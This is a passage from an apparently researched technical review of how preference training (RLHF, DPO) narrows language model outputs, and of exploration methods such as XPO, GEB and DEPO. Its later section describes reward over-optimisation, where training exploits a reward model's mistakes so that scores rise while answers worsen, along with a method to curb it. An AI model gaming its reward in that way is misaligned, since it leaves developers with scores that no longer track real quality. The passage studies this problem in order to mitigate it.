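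GX-Chen and colleagues also tested a language model with 3 billion parameters. They asked it to choose randomly between 1 and 2, and rewarded both numbers equally as long as the format was right. They repeated ordinary training at several values of β, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which it was already more likely to give before training.

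This result is more extreme than their theory predicts. When the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the model's starting ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless the model nearly always said 1 before training, something else must also have narrowed its answers. The optimum also can't explain a run that settled on 2. Chance during training is a likely cause. If a batch happens to contain more 1s, training makes 1 more probable, the next batch contains even more of them, and the rarer number can disappear even though nobody judged it worse.

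### Majorities take nearly everything

A single reward also hides disagreement among raters. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what happens when a share p of raters prefers answer A and the rest prefer answer B. The Bradley-Terry model turns this split into a reward difference of log(p/(1 − p)). Training divides the difference by β, so the odds of A over B become

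π*(A)/π*(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

If 80 per cent of raters prefer A, the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. Training a model that starts with equal probabilities raises these odds to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, they become about a million to 1, and the model gives A 99.9999 per cent of the time. If only 55 per cent of raters prefer A, the model still gives it 88 per cent of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, and at 0.01 a 55 per cent majority would be enough for the model to give A practically every time. The model's answers would match the split among raters only if β were 1.

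A similar result holds for more than two answers if a single scale of rewards describes the raters' choices. The optimum then depends on the share of people who would rank each answer first. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four policies get 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent. If the reference model gave all four equally often, the optimal model with β at 0.1 would recommend the most popular one 99.996 per cent of the time.

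This narrowing hinders discovery because better answers often start out with minority support. Perhaps 20 per cent of raters have cooked beans in salted water and know that it works. Preference training would remove their answer almost as thoroughly as if no rater recognised it. Slocum and colleagues give an example from geometry, where 60 per cent of preferred solutions use one technique and 40 per cent use another. If a hard problem needs the less popular technique, a model with β at 0.1 would try it in fewer than one attempt in 50.

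Developers should sometimes want to amplify the majority's preference. In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and researchers believe that much of this was random error. If raters share one view and occasionally make mistakes, following the majority removes the mistakes. But the formula treats the 20 per cent in the minority the same way whether they made a mistake or know something the others don't, because the comparisons look the same in both cases.

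Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues instead credit the penalty with preventing collapse, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to maximising expected reward, which the penalty opposes. They disagree mostly because they use different standards of comparison. With no penalty, the optimum is a single top-scoring answer, so any penalty makes the answers more varied. But a penalty with β at 0.1 still leaves the answers far less varied than the raters' actual opinions.

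People also use "collapse" in different senses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the penalty prevents collapse, defined as an answer with a positive starting probability falling to exactly zero. A probability of 0.002 per cent for the third joke does not count as collapse by that definition. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward answer to keep a high probability, which is the more useful test of whether users are likely to see the joke again.

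### Dividing up the blame

In the example of the three jokes, training leaves the first joke 46,656 times as likely as the third. The pretrained model was already 6 times as likely to produce the first joke, at 60 per cent against 10 per cent. The raters, who mildly prefer the familiar, favoured the first joke over the third by odds of about 2.45 to 1. The objective raises those odds to the power 1/β, here the tenth power, which gives 7,776. Multiplying by the original 6 gives 46,656.

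Changing one ingredient at a time shows how much they depend on one another:

| Conditions | First joke | Second joke | Third joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| No typicality bias, β = 0.1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Typicality bias with α = 0.5, β = 0.1 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.002% |
| Same bias, but β = 1 | 70.3% | 24.9% | 4.8% |
| Same bias and β = 0.1, but equal starting probabilities | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| No typicality bias, but 55% of raters prefer the first joke to each of the others, β = 0.1 | 91.8% | 6.2% | 2.1% |

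The raters' bias alone narrows the answers modestly, and most of the narrowing in the second row occurs because the objective amplifies that bias. If the rewards are equal, there is no difference to amplify. Typicality bias also has no effect if the pretrained model assigns all the answers equal probability, at least if the answers raters find typical are the ones the model makes probable. The last row shows that any other slight preference for the first joke would have a similar effect, so removing the raters' typicality bias would not be enough to prevent narrowing.

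The pretrained model probably also influences the reward, because a reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian et al., 2026) examined ten leading open reward models and found that those built on Llama tended to favour language about agency, while those built on Gemma tended to favour language about communion (warmth and connection with others). The difference appeared even when the preference data and training process were identical, and the paper traced it to the probabilities of the underlying language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model can favour the writing style of its own base model regardless of quality. If the language model being trained shares that base, its most typical answers get extra reward, just as they would from raters with a positive α. Answers could therefore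 narrow somewhat towards the familiar even if every human rater were indifferent to familiarity.

More comparisons would estimate the same rewards more precisely, but they would not remove the narrowing that the objective specifies. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, distinguish this from errors due to limited data, which shrink as data accumulate. They studied four small chat models that answered questions from three large public surveys. Initially, for three of the models, two answers to the same question typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. The researchers then trained all four models to imitate real survey responses, without raters or a reward. With enough examples, the variety of each model's answers came close to that of the people surveyed. Evidently, language models can give varied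 answers when they are trained toward a varied target, even if earlier training has made them repetitive.

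## Where diversity was lost in the training of Olmo 3

The formula for the optimal model explains how preference training can narrow answers, but chatbots usually go through other training too. Developers first train the base model to imitate sample answers, a step called *supervised fine-tuning*. After preference training, they often add reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. Any of these stages could narrow the answers, and outsiders can rarely tell which one did because few developers publish the intermediate models.

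The Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints for Olmo 3, its open family of language models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of these checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from school mathematics to short stories.

### Three routes from one base model

The first route produced Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Think was first trained to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. It was then trained with DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, and after that with reinforcement learning that used checkable rewards and no KL penalty.

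Instruct, which answers directly, went through the same three stages with different data. It started from the version of Think produced by supervised fine-tuning, rather than from the base model. Its supervised stage used about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources, including several GPT models. Its preference stage used about 260,000 pairs, some of them judged by a GPT model, so any loss of diversity at this stage might not reflect human preferences.

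The third route skipped imitation and preference training and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. This produced six RL-Zero models, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or general tasks.

### Measuring how much sixteen answers differ

Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and the researchers compared only the final answers, without Think's reasoning. Their main measure was semantic diversity. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, turns each answer into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. Diversity is then

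D = 1 − (average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers)

Suppose a model gives three answers about cooking beans. Two recommend an overnight soak in different words, and the third says the beans are too old. If the similarities between the three pairs of answers are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, their average is 0.6 and D is 0.4. If the third answer also recommended soaking and every similarity were 0.9, D would be 0.1.

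The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. If the 16 answers consist of two unrelated answers, each repeated eight times, the score is 2. The researchers also counted distinct word sequences and used a language model to check how often answers contradicted each other.

These measures can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in Think, while the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Think used more varied wording to tell much the same stories. But semantic diversity can also be misleading. A base model that goes off topic scores high, and two proofs of the same theorem may score low even if one contains a new idea.

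### Imitation narrowed the answers first

The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity and averaged over the 15 tasks. The first figure in each row compares a model with the base model, and each later figure compares it with the model from the stage before:

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
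|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Think had lost most of its diversity before its training included any preference pairs. DPO then removed 4 of its remaining 38 points of diversity, about a tenth. In Instruct, DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, more than a third. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's answers are already nearly alike, the preferred and rejected answers are alike too, so DPO has little difference to learn from.

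The figure of −38 for Instruct is relative to the base model. Instruct's supervised stage started from the narrowed Think model and raised diversity from 38 to 62 per cent of the base model's level. Imitation can therefore widen or narrow the range of a model's answers, and the effect probably depends heavily on how varied the sources are.

The losses also varied widely between tasks. For summaries of news articles, Instruct lost 53 per cent of the base model's diversity at the DPO stage and 20 per cent at the supervised stage. For stories, it lost 49 per cent at the supervised stage, 9 per cent at DPO and 4 per cent in reinforcement learning. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, the losses at those three stages were 65, 11 and 1 per cent. Imitation in the supervised stage thus caused most of the loss on the tasks where one would most want an unusual answer.

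This evidence does not rule out preference training as a cause of the lost diversity, though. The two routes ended at almost the same level, and they differed in starting point, imitation data and preference data, so the effects of these differences can't be separated. No run applied DPO directly to the base model, which would have shown how much diversity DPO removes when no other fine-tuning has already reduced it. Some of the GPT models that Instruct imitated had also been trained with RLHF, so part of the loss that appears to come from imitation may have come from the preference training of those models.

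RL-Zero kept its diversity partly because training changed it so little. Its six versions solved between 50 and 61 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K on the first try. The base model solved 56 per cent, Instruct 80 and Think 93.

The older case against RLHF draws heavily on *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023). They used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 inputs. RLHF made the answers to a given input substantially less varied than supervised fine-tuning alone did, and on some measures even the answers to different inputs became more alike. But the RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar kinds of input.

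Kirk and colleagues, however, compared against the supervised model, so their result leaves out any diversity that imitation had already removed. It is compatible with the Olmo 3 figures, since Instruct also lost diversity after its supervised stage. Skobelev and colleagues point out that the 2023 study found no meaningful loss on its second task, following general instructions. The answer also depends on the measure. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) separated variety in the model's choice of the next token from variety in whole answers, and found that supervised and reward-based training affected the two differently.

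Reasoning before answering may be another cause of the lost diversity. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning, the diversity of the models' news summaries rose from 0.091 to 0.220, not far below the base model's 0.279. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that skipping the reasoning brought back no diversity. The summaries also got much worse. A judge model rated them above the reference summaries 50 per cent of the time, down from 98 per cent with reasoning. On most other tasks, skipping the reasoning did little for diversity.

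### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right ones

Some loss of diversity is welcome, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated diversity twice, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. If diversity falls only in the full set, the model has mostly dropped its errors, but if it falls just as far among the correct answers, the model is also giving a narrower range of correct answers.

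They report these shares of the loss as narrowing among correct answers:

| Task | Share of the loss |
|---|---|
| IFEval (obeying instructions about format) | 83% |
| Three mathematics tasks | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

The 38 per cent figure for MBPP looks wrong. Between the base model and Think, diversity fell by 0.202 over all answers (from 0.291 to 0.089) and by 0.132 among correct answers (from 0.196 to 0.064), which is 65 per cent of the total drop. The same calculation for Instruct gives 62 per cent, so 38 per cent may be the share that came from dropping errors. The HumanEval figure is fragile because the base model solved only 14 per cent of those problems even with 16 tries, which leaves few correct programs to compare.

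There was little variety to lose in mathematics. The base model's correct answers to GSM8K problems amounted to 1.7 effectively different ones, compared with 1.3 for Think. In geometry, sets of 16 answers from the narrowed models included at least one correct answer more often than sets from the base model did.

The results on TruthfulQA, whose questions cover topics that many people hold false beliefs about, showed the opposite pattern. The base model answered 28.5 per cent of the questions correctly at least once in 16 tries, compared with 19.3 per cent for Think and 19.6 per cent for Instruct. For all three models, taking the most common of the 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, because the most common answer was often the popular misconception. The differences between the models are modest, and all three scored poorly. Still, they suggest that training removed some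 true answers that raters would be likely to miss, though the people who wrote the questions already knew those answers.

### Better stories of fewer kinds

Stories have no answer key, so this split is not possible for creative writing. Karouzos and colleagues instead asked GPT-4.1 mini which of two stories was better, swapping their order so that neither benefited from coming first. It preferred Think's stories to the base model's in 97.3 per cent of comparisons, and Instruct's equally often. Yet for each of these models, the effective number of different stories per prompt had fallen from the base model's 6.9 to 2.6. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety, and GPT-4.1 mini preferred their stories in only about half of comparisons.

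For someone who wants one good story, this is plainly an improvement. Much of the base model's variety probably consisted of stories that drifted or ignored the prompt, and these are no loss. Whether anything valuable was also lost depends on who is reading and how many stories they are willing to read. The judge still preferred about one base-model story in 37 to the Think story it was compared with. If the chance were the same for every story, an editor who read 100 of them would have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one that the judge preferred to a given story from Think. Some of those wins may be mistakes by the judge, and few people want to read 100 stories to find one. But a search for something unusual works in roughly this way, and a model that keeps retelling two or three stories is poorly suited to it.

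Some of the narrowing brought little visible gain in quality. After its supervised stage, Instruct already won 93 per cent of comparisons with the base model. The two later stages raised this to 97 per cent and reduced the remaining diversity by about a quarter. The later stories may have been much better than the earlier ones, but a score so close to 100 left little room to show the improvement. The judge was also a language model, and it may have favoured familiar stories.

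### Counting distinct answers that work

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, included quality in their measure of diversity. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task described only the input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and let the model decide what the program should do with it. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results on all the tests. The score was the number of distinct valid programs divided by the number of attempts, usually 32.

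By this score, preference-tuned models did better than base models and models with supervised fine-tuning alone, although the advantage over supervised models was clear for reinforcement learning but not for DPO. The preference-tuned models' valid programs were more repetitive, but these models scored higher because many more of their programs ran. In creative writing, where GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity, preference-tuned models also scored higher.

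This seems to reverse the usual conclusion, but it may hold only for a limited number of attempts. Suppose a wide model writes a valid program 25 per cent of the time, spread evenly over 100 kinds, while a narrow model does so 90 per cent of the time but can write only 10 kinds. In 32 attempts, the wide model produces about 7.7 distinct valid programs on average and the narrow one about 9.5. In 1,000 attempts, the wide model produces about 92 and the narrow one only 10. Shypula and colleagues did not test larger numbers of attempts, but they recommend doing so. They also set a low threshold for quality, because a program can run without doing anything useful.

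Fine-tuned models sometimes also have too much variety, as with the survey answers described earlier. Skobelev and colleagues (September 2026) compared programs from four small chat models with people's accepted solutions to the same problems. They divided the average structural similarity between two of a model's programs by the average similarity between two people's. The four models started with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one wrote more varied programs than people did. The researchers counted any program with valid syntax, so some of the extra variety may have come from mistakes. Further training on human solutions moved ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1.

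They also prove a limit on how far such training can miss. Let C be the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, or their expected similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

If two people's answers match 30 per cent of the time and the divergence is 0.01, the model's answers match between 20 and 40 per cent of the time. A model that closely imitates its sources must therefore be about as varied or as repetitive as they are. This fits what happened to Think, which learned from two repetitive teachers and became repetitive too.

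### Perspectives that a prompt no longer brings back

A narrow model may still give the answers it has stopped offering if a user asks for them, in which case little has been lost. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* with questions on which two cultural values lead to different but reasonable decisions, such as whether to follow a personal ambition or the wishes of one's family. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, using supervised fine-tuning on all three, and also DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

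The models soon took the trained side by default, even on topics absent from the training. With supervised fine-tuning, this happened on nearly all questions on these topics early in the first pass through the data. The models more gradually lost *steerability*, the researchers' term for the ability to take the other side when a prompt explicitly tells them to. The loss grew with more training and with a weaker KL penalty. When steering failed on a multiple-choice question, the model picked the trained side regardless of which side the prompt asked for. Some models that failed this way could still argue for the other side in their own words, but that ability also declined with further training.

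The models may have been refusing to follow the instruction, or they may have lost track of which answer belonged to which side. To find out, Dierking and colleagues asked them only to identify the answer that matched a described value. In most cases where steering failed, the models failed at this too. Extra training on these identification questions alone restored much of the lost steerability and left the default mostly unchanged. That suggests the other perspective had become hard to reach rather than vanished, although the extra training also supplied correct labels.

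This training was deliberately one-sided and much cruder than a commercial chatbot's, so it is weak evidence of how much steerability real products have lost. It does show that better prompting cannot be relied on to undo narrowing. Dierking and colleagues propose training a model so that each perspective appears in its answers at a chosen frequency. But a developer has to name the perspectives first, so this method cannot protect an idea that nobody has thought of.

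None of these studies tested whether the answers that disappeared included anything both new and true. To find out, researchers would have to collect answers that a base model gives and its fine-tuned version does not, discard the nonsense, and test the rest. The study that had people carry out research ideas shows how much work that can take.

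## Exploration methods that look for answers nobody has rated

Once training has made an answer very rare, raters stop seeing it. Developers can counter this by collecting new comparisons throughout training and by making the model generate answers whose quality is still uncertain. Without the second step, the new comparisons mostly cover answers the model already favours.

Suppose the reference model gives the bean recipe with a sequence of temperatures once in a million answers, and the recipe earns one point more reward than the standard advice. With β at 0.05, the optimal model would give the recipe 99.8 per cent of the time. But if each round of training draws two answers from the current model, the recipe appears about once in 500,000 rounds.

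*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes online DPO's sampling as *passive exploration* because the only variety comes from randomness. The paper proves that this can fail even with only two possible answers. For some reference models, online DPO has a fixed chance of staying well short of the optimum for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. That is about 134,000 rounds when β is 0.01 and 36 billion when β is 0.005, so passive exploration fails for longest when a weak penalty would let the model change most.

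### One round of XPO

Their alternative, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), uses a principle from reinforcement learning called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. The learner acts on the most favourable view of the world that its data still allow. If that view is correct, the learner collects a high reward, and if it is wrong, the result helps to correct it. One round of XPO goes like this:

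1. The program draws a prompt and samples one answer from the current model and one from the reference model.
2. A rater picks the better answer, and the program adds this comparison to those from earlier rounds.
3. Training looks for the model with the lowest loss on all the comparisons so far, including a term that encourages exploration.
4. The resulting model becomes the current model for the next round.

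The loss in the third step is

L(π) = λ · Σ log π(y_ref|x) − Σ log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss, where y_w is the answer that won a comparison and y_l is the one that lost. This sum is small when the model has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The first sum, the exploration bonus, runs over the answers y_ref that the reference model supplied in each round. The total loss falls as the model makes those answers less probable, and λ sets the weight of the bonus.

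Suppose a reference model recommends soaking 60 per cent of the time, simmering without a soak 39 per cent, and the temperature recipe 1 per cent. If raters have compared only the first two, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between those two answers' probabilities. A model that halves both, to 30 and 19.5 per cent, and gives the temperature recipe the remaining 50.5 per cent has the same DPO loss as the reference model, but the bonus makes its total loss lower. In the next round, a rater will probably see the temperature recipe. If she likes it, the increase was justified, and if she doesn't, the DPO loss will now push its probability down.

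Real text allows vastly more than three answers, and most of the unrated ones are nonsense. Which of them gain from the bonus depends on how the network generalises from the comparisons it was trained on, so a large λ could easily do harm.

### Regret and coverage

Researchers usually judge exploration methods by their *regret*, which is the total gap, over all rounds, between the optimal model's expected reward and the current model's, both after the KL penalty. A model that stays half a point short has a regret of 500 after 1,000 rounds. If regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, running 100 times as many rounds cuts the average shortfall per round to a tenth.

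How quickly a method can learn depends on *coverage*, meaning how well its source of answers represents those a good model would give. One measure of coverage is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under any model that training could produce to its probability under the reference model. For the one-in-a-million recipe, that ratio is about a million. Because training divides rewards by β, the possible ratio grows exponentially as β shrinks. With β at 0.05, a reward advantage of one point allows a ratio of 485 million. Earlier guarantees for passive exploration depended on this ratio, so they grew exponentially too.

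XPO's guarantee depends instead on *coverability*, which is the same ratio calculated for the best possible source of answers. If only two recipes exist, a source that gives each one half the time has a ratio of at most 2, however rare one of them is under the reference model. The number of comparisons XPO needs grows in proportion to coverability, and halving the tolerated shortfall requires about four times as many comparisons. The guarantee assumes that the program finds the model with the lowest loss, and Xie and colleagues expect this to become harder as β gets smaller.

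The bound in the guarantee also still grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Suppose two recipes are 8 and 10 points better than a bad one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first loses to the bad recipe about once in 3,000 comparisons and the second about once in 22,000. Telling the two good recipes apart by comparing each with the bad one would take thousands of comparisons, although a direct comparison would favour the better one 88 per cent of the time.

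Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that XPO's sampling rule can get stuck on this problem. In their example, the reference model nearly always gives a bad answer, and two rare answers are much better, with one scoring two points higher than the other. Because XPO compares each new answer with one from the reference model, both good answers win almost every time. If the reference model gives them rarely enough, the trained model can keep giving them equally often for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the reward range. The proof guarantees only a one in 64 chance of this, so it doesn't show that the failure is typical. SELM (self-exploring language models), published at about the same time as XPO, uses the same sampling rule.

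A third method from that period, VPO (value-incentivised preference optimisation), samples both answers from the current model. It can fail to find a good answer even if that answer was common to begin with. Li and Yan describe three answers that start out equally likely, one worth 1 and the others worth 0. If the first comparison happens to leave out the good answer, the two bad ones might still be much better than the good one as far as the data show, so VPO makes both more probable. The next comparison is between the two bad answers again, which gives no information about how they compare with the good one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, there is at least a 16 per cent chance that the model stays half a point short of the optimum for 11,000 rounds.

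Li and Yan's method compares an answer from the current model with one from the previous round's model. The standard of comparison rises as the model improves, so good answers soon compete with each other. They prove a bound on regret that does not grow exponentially with any parameter of the problem, which they believe is the first such bound. In exchange, regret grows slightly faster with the number of rounds. They ran no experiments, and the proof covers a fixed list of answers to a single question. The bound increases with the length of that list, which is extremely long when the answers are paragraphs of text.

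### A bonus that can favour familiar answers

In much of the theory behind these methods, the exploration bonus applies to the reward model. Training fits the reward model to the comparisons while also pushing up the highest reward achievable after the penalty. Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that this form of the bonus doesn't produce exploration.

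With the standard KL penalty, the bonus has no effect on the trained model. Adding ten points to every reward raises the bonus by ten, but it doesn't change the optimal model or the predicted comparisons, which depend only on differences between rewards. The reward model can therefore increase the bonus without favouring any unrated answer.

With the forward KL penalty, the bonus reduces to −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is highest when the model is identical to the reference model. The bonus is meant to encourage exploration, but here it pulls the model back towards the answers it started with.

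This finding applies more to the general theory than to the implemented methods. XPO, SELM and VPO all use approximations or adjustments that avoid the problem, and the XPO loss above lowers the probability of the reference model's usual answers. Li and colleagues treat these implemented versions as special cases of their method, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB). GEB takes a quantity that grows as the model's probability for an answer falls, such as 1/π(y|x), and averages it over answers from the reference model. Common answers dominate that average, so the bonus lowers their probability most. The bonus works under several kinds of penalty. In practice, the implementation applies it only to answers that raters rejected, to avoid making the preferred ones less likely.

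GEB uses rarity under the reference model as a substitute for uncertainty. The two often go together, but an answer may be rare because it is plainly bad, in which case getting it rated provides little information.

Li and colleagues tested GEB on Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, both now old and small. Each went through three rounds of training on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, with a reward model as the rater. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won against its starting model, using the standard KL penalty:

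| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with new comparisons, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

GEB beat plain DPO by 1.2 to 2.6 points. Its lead over the best earlier exploration method was at most 1.3 points, small enough that chance could explain it. The earlier methods did not reliably beat DPO, and XPO and VPO did worse than plain DPO on Llama 3. As a check, the researchers trained with the bonus that, according to their proof, has no effect, and the results matched those of plain DPO exactly.

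The models worked best when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth of the main loss. A larger bonus interfered with learning from the comparisons. A bonus this small would probably not change the answers much, and the share of four-token sequences that were distinct barely changed, from 84.2 per cent with plain DPO to between 84.2 and 84.5 per cent with GEB.

A mathematics experiment gives stronger evidence, because it used problems on which exploration should matter. The researchers took 17,000 problems, removed those that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two tries, and trained on the remaining 12,000, using a program to check the answers. On three test sets, models trained with GEB solved an average of 62 to 63 per cent of problems at least once in 16 tries, compared with 57 per cent for DPO. So exploration seems to help most when the starting model rarely produces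 a good answer.

### Methods from 2026

A better measure of uncertainty would take account of what raters have already compared. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this with a method called DEPO. It represents each answer by a list of 512 numbers taken from the network's internal activity. The difference between two lists, ψ, describes how the two answers differ. The program keeps a running matrix V of the differences in all past comparisons, and the bonus for a new pair increases with

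√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

Suppose answers could differ only in length and cooking method, and raters have seen 100 pairs that differed only in length. In a simple version of the calculation, the value is about 0.1 for another pair that differs in length and 1 for a pair that differs in cooking method. This tenfold difference favors asking raters about cooking method next.

After three rounds of training, Llama 3 tuned with DEPO won 74.1 per cent of comparisons with the starting model on prompts like those used in training. The win rate was 72.5 per cent with DPO, 72.9 per cent with XPO, and 73.2 per cent with POPO, an exploration method from 2025. Each of these figures has an uncertainty of more than half a point. The gap between DEPO and DPO was wider on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge, where DEPO scored 41.6 per cent and DPO scored 36.1 per cent.

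Zhang and colleagues also tested which pairs are best to compare. Comparing two answers from the current model gave a better result than comparing one from the previous round's model with one from the reference model. This fits Li and Yan's objection that the reference model is too easy to beat. It fits less well with Xie and colleagues' warning that drawing both answers from the current model can stop exploration altogether when β is small. Three rounds on ordinary prompts may be too mild a test for that failure to appear.

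These methods assume that a single scale of rewards explains the raters' choices. But preferences can go in a circle, with most raters choosing recipe A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Nash learning* handles such cases by seeking a model whose answers no other model can beat more than half the time, once the penalty is included. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a standard method of this kind can also need a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/β. The paper's own method adds a second model, the explorer, whose answers test the main model where past comparisons give the least information about it. The main model stays close to its own recent answers, which keeps training stable. Nan and colleagues prove that this method avoids the exponential growth.

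A simplified version of the method, DENPO, raised a Llama 3 model's score on AlpacaEval from 34.8 to 58.3 per cent, averaged over three training runs. The standard Nash method reached 53.7 per cent and XPO 47.1 per cent. However, the gain may come more from stability than from discovery. DENPO scored slightly lower than the standard method at the default step size and higher at larger ones. At the largest step size, the standard method scored below the untrained model.

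### What these experiments discovered

In the chat experiments on XPO, GEB, DEPO and DENPO, a fixed reward model replaced human raters. Such a model already assigns a score to every possible answer, including those nobody has sampled, so a successful exploration method finds high-scoring answers with fewer comparisons than usual. Those answers were unrated, and some may have been so rare that passive sampling would never have produced them, but they did not lie outside the preferences the reward model had learned.

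In some of DEPO's tests, the same reward model supplied the training labels and judged the final answers, so the win rates cannot show whether people would have liked those answers. Other tests used different language models as judges, which is better, but those models were also trained before the experiment and may rate answers much as the reward model does.

DEPO measured variety using the network's representation of the answers and found that its comparisons covered a wider range of differences than DPO's. That is useful for exploration, but rephrasing an old recipe can also increase such a measure. To show that exploration had produced a new idea, researchers would have to compare the answers with what people had already written, which none of these measures does.

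The mathematics and programming tests do check answers independently of anyone's taste. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the better of two answers was the program that passed more tests. With DEPO, the model solved 18.8 per cent of medium problems on the first try, compared with 14.5 per cent with DPO. The gain on hard problems was smaller, from 8.7 to 9.7 per cent. Such results can show that a model found answers it rarely produced before, but these problems have known solutions, so a correct answer isn't necessarily new to people.

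Xie and colleagues hope that exploration can eventually take models beyond human abilities. This is plausible when human raters can recognise that an answer is good. But if raters are sceptical of the advice to salt the beans, exploration would only show it to them sooner, and they would still reject it.

### Penalising the unfamiliar

Exploring unfamiliar answers is also risky, because a reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons and its scores are less reliable for answers unlike those it was trained on. When training exploits the reward model's mistakes, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

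In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much less accurate a reward model's scores become on unfamiliar answers. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 8 billion parameters as the "gold" standard to label 30,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels and used them to train a chatbot. They called a token *supported* if, based on the reward model's training data, it could follow the preceding text. A smaller reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9 per cent of comparisons when the answers contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1 per cent when they contained unsupported ones. By the earlier formula for noisy labels, a verdict on unfamiliar answers therefore carries less than a tenth as much information about the gold model's preference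 as a verdict on familiar ones. The share of answers with unsupported tokens also grew during training, so the reward model increasingly had to score the kind of answer it judged least accurately.

Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) changes how the program estimates the value of each next token. Normally, this value is the reward expected from the token and everything that follows it. BSPO keeps the normal estimate for supported tokens and gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value. A second output on the reward model predicts which tokens are supported, so the check adds little computation. Training then moves the chatbot away from unsupported tokens without restricting its choice among supported ones.

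The usual KL penalty, by contrast, also discourages unusual answers that the reward model can score accurately. Suppose the reference model seldom produces answers that recommend checking the age of the beans, but the reward model's training data contain many of them. The KL penalty discourages that advice, while BSPO does not. The temperature recipe, however, appears nowhere in the data. If any step in it is an unsupported continuation, BSPO gives that step the lowest value, even if the recipe is excellent.

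In Dai and colleagues' experiments with reward models of three sizes, the gold model's score kept rising under BSPO. Under most of the five alternatives, including a KL penalty and groups of reward models, the gold score eventually fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. BSPO also let the chatbot move further from its starting point before quality suffered. But the gold model was trained on only 57,000 comparisons, and its scores for strange answers may also be wrong. When the two models' scores for such an answer conflict, the experiment treats the smaller model's score as the mistake, although neither score shows what a person would prefer.

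### Telling a discovery from an error

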